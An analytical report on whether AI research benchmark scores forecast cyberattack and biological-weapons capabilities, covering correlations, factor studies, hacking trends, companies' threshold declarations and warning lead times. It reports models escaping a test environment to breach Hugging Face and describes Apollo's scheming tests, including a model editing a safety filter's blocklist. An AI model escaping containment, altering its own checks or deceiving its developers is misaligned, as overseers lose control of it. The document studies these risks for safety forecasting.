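Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 benchmarks, two of which test biology. If the other 38 each rise by 10 points in a year, the index rises by 9.5 points when the biology scores stay flat and by 11 when they rise by 30 points each. A reader who sees only the index would struggle to tell whether models became much better at biology or didn't improve at it at all. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but a single score per model still doesn't show which skills produced it.

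Anthropic's index is probably more relevant to cyberattack than to biological weapons, if Todd is right that it contains more coding and agentic tasks. But even with growth at 1.9 times the old rate on general tasks, the ability to break into a well-defended network could be growing much faster or much more slowly.

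## Do research scores rise together with cyber and biological capabilities?

Evaluators can check whether dangerous capabilities keep pace with AI research ability by testing a series of models on both and seeing whether the scores move together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a perfectly straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls along a perfectly straight line as the other rises. Scores on almost any two tests of AI models are highly correlated, but this is much weaker evidence of a connection than it seems.

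### Five models and a correlation of 0.96

Suppose a company releases five models one after another, and each takes a test of AI research and a test of hacking.

| Model | Research score | Change | Cyber score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 5 | |
| 2 | 18 | +8 | 17 | +12 |
| 3 | 32 | +14 | 21 | +4 |
| 4 | 38 | +6 | 35 | +14 |
| 5 | 52 | +14 | 40 | +5 |

The research and cyber scores have a correlation of 0.96, but the changes in the two scores from one model to the next have a correlation of about −1.0. The research score rose most when the cyber score rose least. A developer that used the research score to warn of cyber risk would have worried about model 3, which was only slightly better at hacking than model 2, and relaxed about model 4, which had the largest gain in hacking ability.

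The research and cyber scores correlate so well because both rose with every release. The cyber scores correlate even more closely (0.99) with release order, numbered 1 to 5 in the first column, so a model's place in the sequence predicts its cyber score better than its research score does.

The example is imaginary, and four changes would be too few to establish anything about real models. Changes in scores are also noisier than the scores themselves. If each score has a random error of about 5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 7 (5 × √2), which could easily obscure a typical gain of 10. A weak correlation between changes therefore doesn't prove that two capabilities are unrelated. Another approach is to compare models that different companies release within the same few months, because time can't explain much of the difference between them.

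Real benchmark data have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories, but only 0.68 between benchmarks from the same category. If scores moved together because of similar subject matter, we would expect the correlation to be higher within categories. Epoch AI warns that the results depend heavily on which models took each test. It explains in a later post that METR's time horizons correlate highly with other benchmarks partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

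### One general factor, or several

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden variables that would explain why scores on many tests are correlated. Psychologists developed it because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they called the main hidden variable g.

Language models show a similar pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites an earlier study of 591 models in which one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. These results favour the common-cause view, in which general capability underlies both research scores and dangerous capabilities.

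Other studies have found three or eight factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these disagreements to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow. A factor analysis can only find skills that the tests cover, so written exams will not show whether laboratory skill is separate from other skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge. That figure may come from as few as five models, but it is relevant because coding is central to most research tests and knowledge is central to most biology tests.

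Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined how much of the general factor reflects models' release dates. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations (each one model at one level of effort) had taken all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with an interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, but a large general factor probably remains, which means that some models are better than others of the same age at most things.

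A related study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), removed the effect of model size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that a typical pair of tests has in common, which fell from about 41% to about 23%.

Controlling for a model's release date can remove too much, because newer models are better for real reasons, and general capability is what matters on the common-cause view. But forecasters already know the release date, so a research score is useful to them only for what it adds to that.

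Zhu also tested whether four of the benchmarks, which cover professional work and tasks with many steps, measure something the other benchmarks don't. The four did not form a separate factor under a rule fixed in advance. But when Zhu hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average. This advantage held for the linear methods that fitted the data best but disappeared with methods based on decision trees.

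The two answers can both be right because they use different standards. Tests need to share a lot of variation to count as a separate factor, but even a little extra information can improve a prediction. Prediction matters more to a developer deciding whether to track research scores as well as a general index, and Zhu's results suggest that the extra information is real but small. They don't show how well any score forecasts later danger, because Zhu predicted scores for models on the same leaderboard on the same day, and none of the twelve benchmarks is a dedicated test of cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities.

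Research scores may add more to predictions of cyberattack ability than Zhu's average suggests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a large general component and a possible second one, of only borderline significance, that is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. If the second component is real, tests of research engineering and hacking probably both depend on it, since both require an agent to work through many steps at a computer. Two models with the same general score could then differ in both abilities together, and the research score would help predict which was better at hacking. It would help much less in predicting scores on a written biology exam.

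A few indexes include dangerous fields. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, puts 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would be expected to solve three quarters, whether the tasks were in hacking or in science. Like Anthropic's index, this scale can't show whether ability in one field is growing faster than in the others. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added cybersecurity benchmarks to its collection in June 2026, so better data may be coming. But nobody appears to have published a factor analysis that combines tests of AI research with dedicated tests of cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities and removes the effect of release date.

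### Doubling times for hacking and software

Cyberattack has the best series of measurements over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI had experts attempt more than a third of the tasks and used estimated times for the rest. It estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert that long. To compare these results with research skills, AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for software tasks.

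| Series | Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI's cyber tasks | February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, without Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR's software tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

The 4.7-month and 4.2-month figures are the fairest to compare because both describe models released since late 2024. They are close, as the common-cause view predicts. Some of the similarity may arise because METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

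In November 2025, extending AISI's cyber trend would have predicted growth of 2.8 times a year, less than half the rate AISI estimated three months later. A forecast that assumed AI's hacking skills would improve as fast as its software skills would probably have been closer. This is some of the best evidence that skills close to AI research can improve forecasts of cyberattack capability, but it is a single case, and AISI fitted METR's data after the event.

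Two steady exponential trends always look closely related, as the levels did in the five-model example. Sudden changes in pace are more informative, and cyber has had one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded AISI's earlier trends, whereas adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. This suggests a bigger jump in hacking than in software, but neither set of tasks could measure the jump well. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process.

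AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete AISI's other range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The ranges have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

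### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's hacking ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and says the same improvements made it better at fixing security flaws. On this explanation, hacking ability and research scores would have a common cause, because code, reasoning and autonomy are also the skills that most raise scores on tests of research engineering.

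It is also the developer's own account, and no experiment supports it. Anthropic could test it by training similar models with different amounts of coding practice and comparing how well they hack. The claim also leaves open how much heavy training on ordinary code contributed. That training may matter because an engineer who can read a large program closely already has much of the skill needed to find its flaws.

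The size of the jump would have been hard to predict from any research score. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. The figures for ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two academic benchmarks, come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

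| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Milder crashes caused in about a thousand open-source projects | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program in the same exercise | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control of the browser engine, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

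Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but on the hardest tests Opus 4.6 had almost no successes, so a ratio would mean little there. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a similar pattern, with continued improvement on short hacking exercises and significant gains on simulated multi-step attacks.

Arithmetic can explain much of this. If an attack needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, the whole attack works 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). If the model's success rate on each step rises to 85%, the attack works about 20% of the time. Making each step 1.4 times as reliable therefore makes the attack succeed more than 30 times as often.

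A dangerous capability can therefore jump while general capability rises fairly smoothly. The earlier equations for the common-cause view assume a straight-line relationship, so they would not capture such a jump. Research scores might still rank models correctly by hacking ability but greatly understate the difference between two of them.

Even within hacking, the rate of progress depends on the measure. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to steal money from simulated copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount the best models could steal doubled every 1.1 months before Claude Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. AISI's time horizon, by contrast, was doubling every 4.7 months. Anyone converting a rise in research scores into a rise in cyber risk would first have to choose one of these measures.

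The ability seems to carry over to real software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed far more serious security flaws around the time of Mythos Preview's launch, which suggests that defenders were using AI to find them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models in one of its cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These attacks required much the same work as AI research, including reading code, running experiments and correcting errors, so a developer testing only for research skill would have learnt something relevant from a high score.

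### Biology in exams and in the laboratory

Biology has plenty of test scores but far fewer measurements of what people can do with a model's help. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind accepted that evaluators can't directly check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, though they can check whether a model would help someone pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. Similarly, *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, mainly measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out a procedure.

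By mid-2025, the best models outperformed experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half were randomly given access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

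Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the difference could easily be chance. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

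The trial is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than these figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold improvement on such tasks with those models is therefore very unlikely, but a twofold one is still possible.

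The trial also used older models. Participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. Research scores have risen a great deal since then, but nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether newer models also help more in the laboratory.

AISI's results are more worrying. The finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus is more precisely 4.7 times the odds, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is a smaller effect than 4.7 times the likelihood. If 20% of people could write a feasible plan without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% could with it, or 2.7 times as many. This finding was about planning, but Transformer also reports that AISI's internal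 studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so the laboratory evidence is mixed.

### Hands, materials and tacit skill

Hacking, like AI research, is done on a computer and gives quick, clear results. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. CSIS attributes the rapid progress in cyberattack to this digital setting and to heavy training on code.

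The need for hands-on skill limits how much better advice can help with laboratory work. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and proper execution, and a novice has a 30% chance of getting the plan right and a 10% chance of carrying it out properly. The project succeeds 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the project succeeds 9% of the time, and even a perfect plan could raise this only to 10%. AI can improve every step of hacking, so success there rises faster and faster as models get better, whereas the gains in the laboratory shrink once planning is no longer the main obstacle. An expert with good technique and a well-equipped laboratory would face a much higher limit, so the same model could add far more danger by helping her.

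Hong and colleagues' results only partly fit the usual explanation for the limit, which is tacit skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI helped little with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could stop making these mistakes of analysis. If so, some biological capabilities may follow research scores more closely than they did in 2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific models that already make fewer such errors.

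Specialised models could also gain cyber or biological capabilities without a rise in their research scores. CSIS describes research published in August 2026 in which scientists used models trained on genomes to design thousands of possible viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work needed experts and extensive laboratory screening, so it doesn't show that novices could do the same. But a model of this kind can become much better at designing viruses without becoming any better at AI research, so a developer watching research scores would see no change. Epoch AI similarly warns that a specialised model can score poorly on Epoch's own index even if it is very capable in its field.

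The number of steps between a score and the harm also matters. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and warned that measurements become less valid as more stand-ins come between them and the real outcome. A research score is perhaps two steps from a real cyberattack, with a hacking test in between, and at least four from a biological weapon, with a knowledge test, a workable plan and laboratory success in between. If the correlation across each step were 0.8, and nothing else connected the stages, the research score would have a correlation of 0.64 with real attacks and 0.41 with weapons.

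The true correlations are unknown, and finding them for biology will take many people and a lot of time. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks in a laboratory to test one generation of models. Testing five generations, as in the imaginary series at the start of this section, would take five such trials, probably larger ones, and each would have to start soon after a new model appeared.

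## Has the research signal come first?

The early-warning argument holds only if research ability appears before the dangers, and correlations between scores can't show whether it does. Since 2025, AI companies have declared several models to be at or near their thresholds for biology, cyberattack and AI research. The dates of these declarations are the closest thing to a public record of which came first.

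### What a test of timing needs

A test of whether research measurements lead wider AI risk would need dated signals, dated outcomes, a rule fixed in advance for identifying each, and enough events to tell a pattern from luck. An economist testing whether building permits lead the economy has decades of monthly figures and several recessions to work with. She dates each fall in permits and dates each recession by a rule that doesn't use permits. She then counts how often the fall came first, by how many months, and how many falls were not followed by a recession.

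A signal can be hard to date because a company may know something long before it says so. Anthropic declared in a filing on 10 November 2026 that its research threshold had been met. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same filing offered the company's shares at $70 to $78 each, so the stock-market listing may have influenced the timing of the declaration. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, which would put the signal nearly four months earlier.

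Outcomes are even harder to measure. A company's declaration that its model has reached a cyber threshold is a judgement of its own tests, so it is a second measurement and not a harm. Real attacks and experiments with people are better outcomes, but few have clear dates. One that does is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had first rated a model High in cyber five months earlier, but it did not rate one Critical until September, after the break-in.

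The date of a signal can shift by a year depending on the rule used to identify it. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic meant the checkpoint as an early warning of wider danger, because it saw this ability as a step towards both automated AI research and other capabilities, such as AI systems copying themselves without help.

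Whether a model has reached the two-hour checkpoint depends on how often it must succeed. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes on METR's tasks, so the best models probably passed two hours by the middle of that year. But the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 27 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon has done lately, it would have reached two hours around July 2026. If 50% success is enough, the research signal came at about the same time as the first declarations on biology and well before OpenAI's first on cyberattack, but if 80% is required, it would have come after both.

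Companies also change their rules as events approach. Anthropic reworded the research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April 2026, though it said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold.

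Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's August risk report also narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading company to adjust a threshold if a harmless model technically crosses it, and to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. If he is right, a company's decision to declare a threshold crossed depends on its overall sense of danger at least as much as on a fixed test score.

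In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan suggests a way to stop people from adjusting a rule to match results they have already seen. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees a model's scores on one set of tests and predicts its results on a second set before anyone runs it. A judge then grades the predictions. Chan suggests comparing them with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as how much computing power was used to train the model.

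This could be adapted to research measurements quite easily. One group of forecasters would see a model's research and general scores, and the other only its general scores. Both would predict how well the next model will do on a hacking test. If the first group isn't more accurate, the research scores add nothing. Although underestimating a dangerous model is the more harmful mistake, Chan warns against simply penalising forecasts that are too low, because forecasters could then do well by always predicting the worst.

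Persuasive evidence would also need at least about five independent cases in which the research signal came before the danger, with no exceptions. If the order were a coin toss, five in a row would happen about 3% of the time. Cases from rival companies are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and react to one another's releases.

A useful warning can also make the test unreliable if people act on it. After its declaration, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard first. If such delays postpone a dangerous capability, the warning will look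 like a false alarm because nothing will have followed it.

### The order of the declarations

No public data meet these conditions. The available evidence is a short list of dates, mostly from documents that companies published with new models.

| Date | Developer | Field | What it declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Google DeepMind | Cyberattack | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning alert, set below the threshold |
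| May 2025 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, because the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Chemical and biological weapons | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning alert |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution |
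| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | GPT-6 Astra rated Critical, the first model to receive that rating |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research | Claude Opus 5.5 treated as having reached the lower weapons threshold; no sustained doubling of research speed |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Research threshold met, because of what the company expects from future models |

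Anthropic's September entry is the most direct comparison, because Anthropic judged the same model in both fields in one document. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, which is the lower of its two weapons thresholds, but it did not find that AI had doubled the pace of research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the document that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

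Seven weeks later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the research threshold met. Zinner compared the versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic still said then that none of its current models had crossed it. The 10 November version dropped that statement.

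Only the test of pace was met. Anthropic did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all of its researchers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have declared any AI research threshold crossed. Yet Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. If that work matched a capable engineer's, it would seem to exceed OpenAI's High threshold for research. But three days of routine work may be worth much less than one day of an engineer's, and OpenAI has published no conversion between the two.

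### Research came last

Taken literally, the table counts against the view that measurements of research capability give early warning of wider risk. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons almost 18 months before it declared its research threshold met, so waiting for that threshold would have delayed them by about that long. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025 and in cyberattack since February 2026, and has rated one Critical in cyberattack, all without declaring a research threshold crossed.

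The pattern is unlikely to be chance, but two companies are weak evidence. If OpenAI had reached its three thresholds in a random order, research would have come last one time in three. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, so research would have come after biology there one time in two. Chance alone would therefore produce the observed order at both companies one time in six.

A company can't take an uncrossed research threshold as evidence that its model is safe in biology or cybersecurity, because models have reached thresholds in those fields while the same company's research threshold stayed uncrossed. Anthropic applied its proxy only to automated research, and no company appears to have declared a threshold crossed for automated research on weapons. The narrower claim that AI systems will automate AI research before weapons research therefore remains untested.

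### Thresholds at different heights

The order of the declarations also depends on how hard each threshold is to reach. If a school gave a swimming badge for one length of the pool and a running badge for finishing a marathon, almost every pupil would earn the swimming badge first, even though children usually learn to run before they learn to swim.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's research threshold requires a much bigger change, either replacing a whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. If the companies had set a lower research threshold, such as saving a researcher a few hours a week, their models would probably have crossed it before any of the dates in the table.

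A small change in where a research threshold is set can greatly change the date when it is declared reached. If the threshold corresponds to some level on Epoch AI's capability index, setting it 16 points lower would have brought the declaration forward by about a year at the recent pace, from after OpenAI's first cyber declaration to before it.

Anthropic's test of pace also has more conditions than its biology test. Zinner notes that, besides the two baselines and the condition about automation, the test requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Each added condition can only delay a declaration.

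Companies have also used different standards of proof. Several early labels were precautions. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did no better overall with AI, which suggests that companies applied some of these labels before the evidence supported them.

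If Anthropic had applied the same precaution to AI research, it would have declared the threshold crossed earlier. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that acted whenever it could not rule out a crossing would have acted then. But Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Under the precautionary rule, research would still have come after biology and OpenAI's first cyber label, but before the Critical label.

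Supporters of the early-warning view can also reply that the research signal was never meant to measure the level of danger. Anthropic's test of pace concerns how fast capabilities are growing, so it should be compared with future outcomes, such as models reaching Anthropic's higher weapons threshold or OpenAI's Critical biology threshold. If the signal is good, models should reach those thresholds sooner than they would have on the trend before the acceleration.

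This reply is reasonable, but it means the record neither supports nor refutes the early-warning view, because almost nothing has had time to follow the declaration of 10 November. The order is more favourable to that view if measured from October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up, since both of OpenAI's cyber declarations came later. But the speed-up was at a different company from those declarations, and METR dated it only in hindsight, so nobody could have acted on it at the time.

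The reading based on height explains the order better than the other, since the definitions differ so plainly. But it does little to justify the thresholds. The companies chose where to put them, and the ones they chose gave no warning of the biological and cyber labels that came first. A developer that wants an early signal would have to put a threshold much lower on the scale of research ability, and then show that a model reaching it tends to become dangerous a predictable time later.

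### Apollo's precursor tests

Apollo Research has checked whether one set of early-warning tests worked for a different danger, scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users and deceives them about it. In May 2024, Apollo designed tests for two abilities it thought a model would need in order to scheme. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets.

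One precursor is self-reasoning, a model's ability to think about its own situation to finish a task. In one test, the model must write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks, so it has to notice that something is altering its output and edit the filter's list. The other precursor is keeping track of what somebody else knows. For example, a model might have to order supplies for a gender reveal party, using a doctor's email that gives the baby's sex, without letting the parent who asked find out. The scheming tests give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers want something else, and record whether it deceives or undermines them.

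Apollo wrote easy, medium and hard versions of every test, with fewer hints in the harder ones. It ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models. The easier versions produced higher scores on average. From easy to medium, scores fell, as expected, in 75.9% of the precursor comparisons and rose in 8.3%. The hard versions were less informative because many models scored zero.

Apollo then looked for pairs of thresholds that would work as an alarm. For example, if the thresholds were 0.3 for precursors and 0.1 for scheming, a model that scored below the first but above the second would be a miss, because it could scheme without setting off the alarm. Apollo tried a ten-by-ten grid of thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often for almost trivial reasons, such as counting only scheming scores above 0.85. Apollo often found misses when the precursor threshold was at least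 as high as the scheming threshold. It judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

The precursor scores also correlated strongly with general capability (0.816), while the scheming scores correlated with it only weakly (0.412, not statistically significant). If general capability were the only link between the two sets of tests, their correlation would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, and precursor scores would account for only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo did find that precursors accounted for little of that variation. The precursors may therefore have been mostly another measure of general ability, which is what the common-cause view predicts for research scores.

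A precursor test is supposed to be easier than the dangerous task it warns about, so that models pass it first. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones. Each hard precursor test tended to depend on one unusual insight, such as noticing the filter without being told about it, and even very capable models missed it. A research threshold would have the same flaw if models reached it only after becoming dangerous in other areas.

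Apollo calls this a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. Its scheming tests measure a model's willingness to deceive as well as its ability, and ability tests are bound to predict willingness poorly. Hacking and laboratory advice depend mainly on ability, so research scores could predict them better. On the other hand, Apollo chose its precursors specifically to predict scheming, and self-reasoning is much closer to scheming than training a model is to growing a virus.

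The experiment also compared scores across models and did not measure months of warning. An AI company could measure this with records it already has. It could take the research, cyber and biology scores of all its past models, choose thresholds using the older models, and check whether those thresholds would have given warning of what the newer ones could do, and how far in advance.

### What forecasters expect to follow

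When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask people what they expect. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, published a pilot survey, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. They were asked whether strong research scores would lead to much faster progress, and whether much faster progress would lead to extreme events.

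The survey defined faster progress by effective compute, which multiplies growth in the computing power used for training by improvements in algorithms. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow 729-fold (9³) a year.

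| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration, with no condition | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when told that AI systems would beat people at month-long projects, while the experts' median hardly moved. Neither group expected to learn much from AI systems beating people on the day-long tasks in METR's RE-Bench, because many of them already expected models to saturate it by 2027. A result that everybody expects can't change a forecast much, so a research score is most useful as a warning when people disagree about whether models will reach it.

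The groups still disagreed widely about what acceleration would lead to. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within one year and a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates substantially, and by similar proportions, when told to assume a threefold acceleration. Similar proportional increases leave such different estimates far apart. For example, tripling would raise 18% to 54% but 0.4% to only 1.2%.

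In their explanations, the experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, would have arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this. They also thought that technical and physical barriers, along with human intervention, would keep even very capable AI from causing a disaster or transforming energy use.

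These forecasts are judgements about what will happen, so they can't validate research measurements. The sample was tiny, METR says it doesn't represent AI experts, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. None of the extreme events was specifically a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so even a perfect forecast would not show how research scores relate to those dangers.

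METR later found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace, but this does not settle the survey's main question either. The finding concerns benchmark scores at one company, while the survey's question was about a threefold rise in the growth of effective compute. That question covers the period to the end of 2028, so no one can compare all the forecasts of acceleration with what happened until then.

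## How delay and noise shorten the warning

Even if research scores rise before dangerous capabilities do, people who rely on the scores lose part of the lead time. Evaluators need results from several models to tell a change of pace from chance. Companies take weeks or months to test a model and publish the results, and weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is.

### From lead time to usable warning

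The accounting is a subtraction:

W = L − D − T − H

The usable warning is the lead time minus the time evaluators take to detect a change, the time they take to test and report it, and the time during which under-elicitation hides it. If a dangerous capability would arrive 18 months after research scores begin to rise faster, and these delays are eight, three and two months, people have five months to respond.

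Subtracting every delay can overstate the lost warning, because a company can draft its report while it waits for the next model. W also depends on who receives the warning. A developer's staff may see internal scores within days, whereas a government may not see them until the company publishes. W can be negative, which means the danger arrives before anyone has confirmed the signal.

### Detecting a doubling

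To illustrate D with round numbers, suppose a capability index has been growing by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. A new model appears every two months, starting at the moment of the change, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. An analyst who knows the old rate fits a straight line to the scores since the change. She concludes that progress has sped up once the line's slope is at least two standard errors above 15.

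The standard error of the slope is

SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

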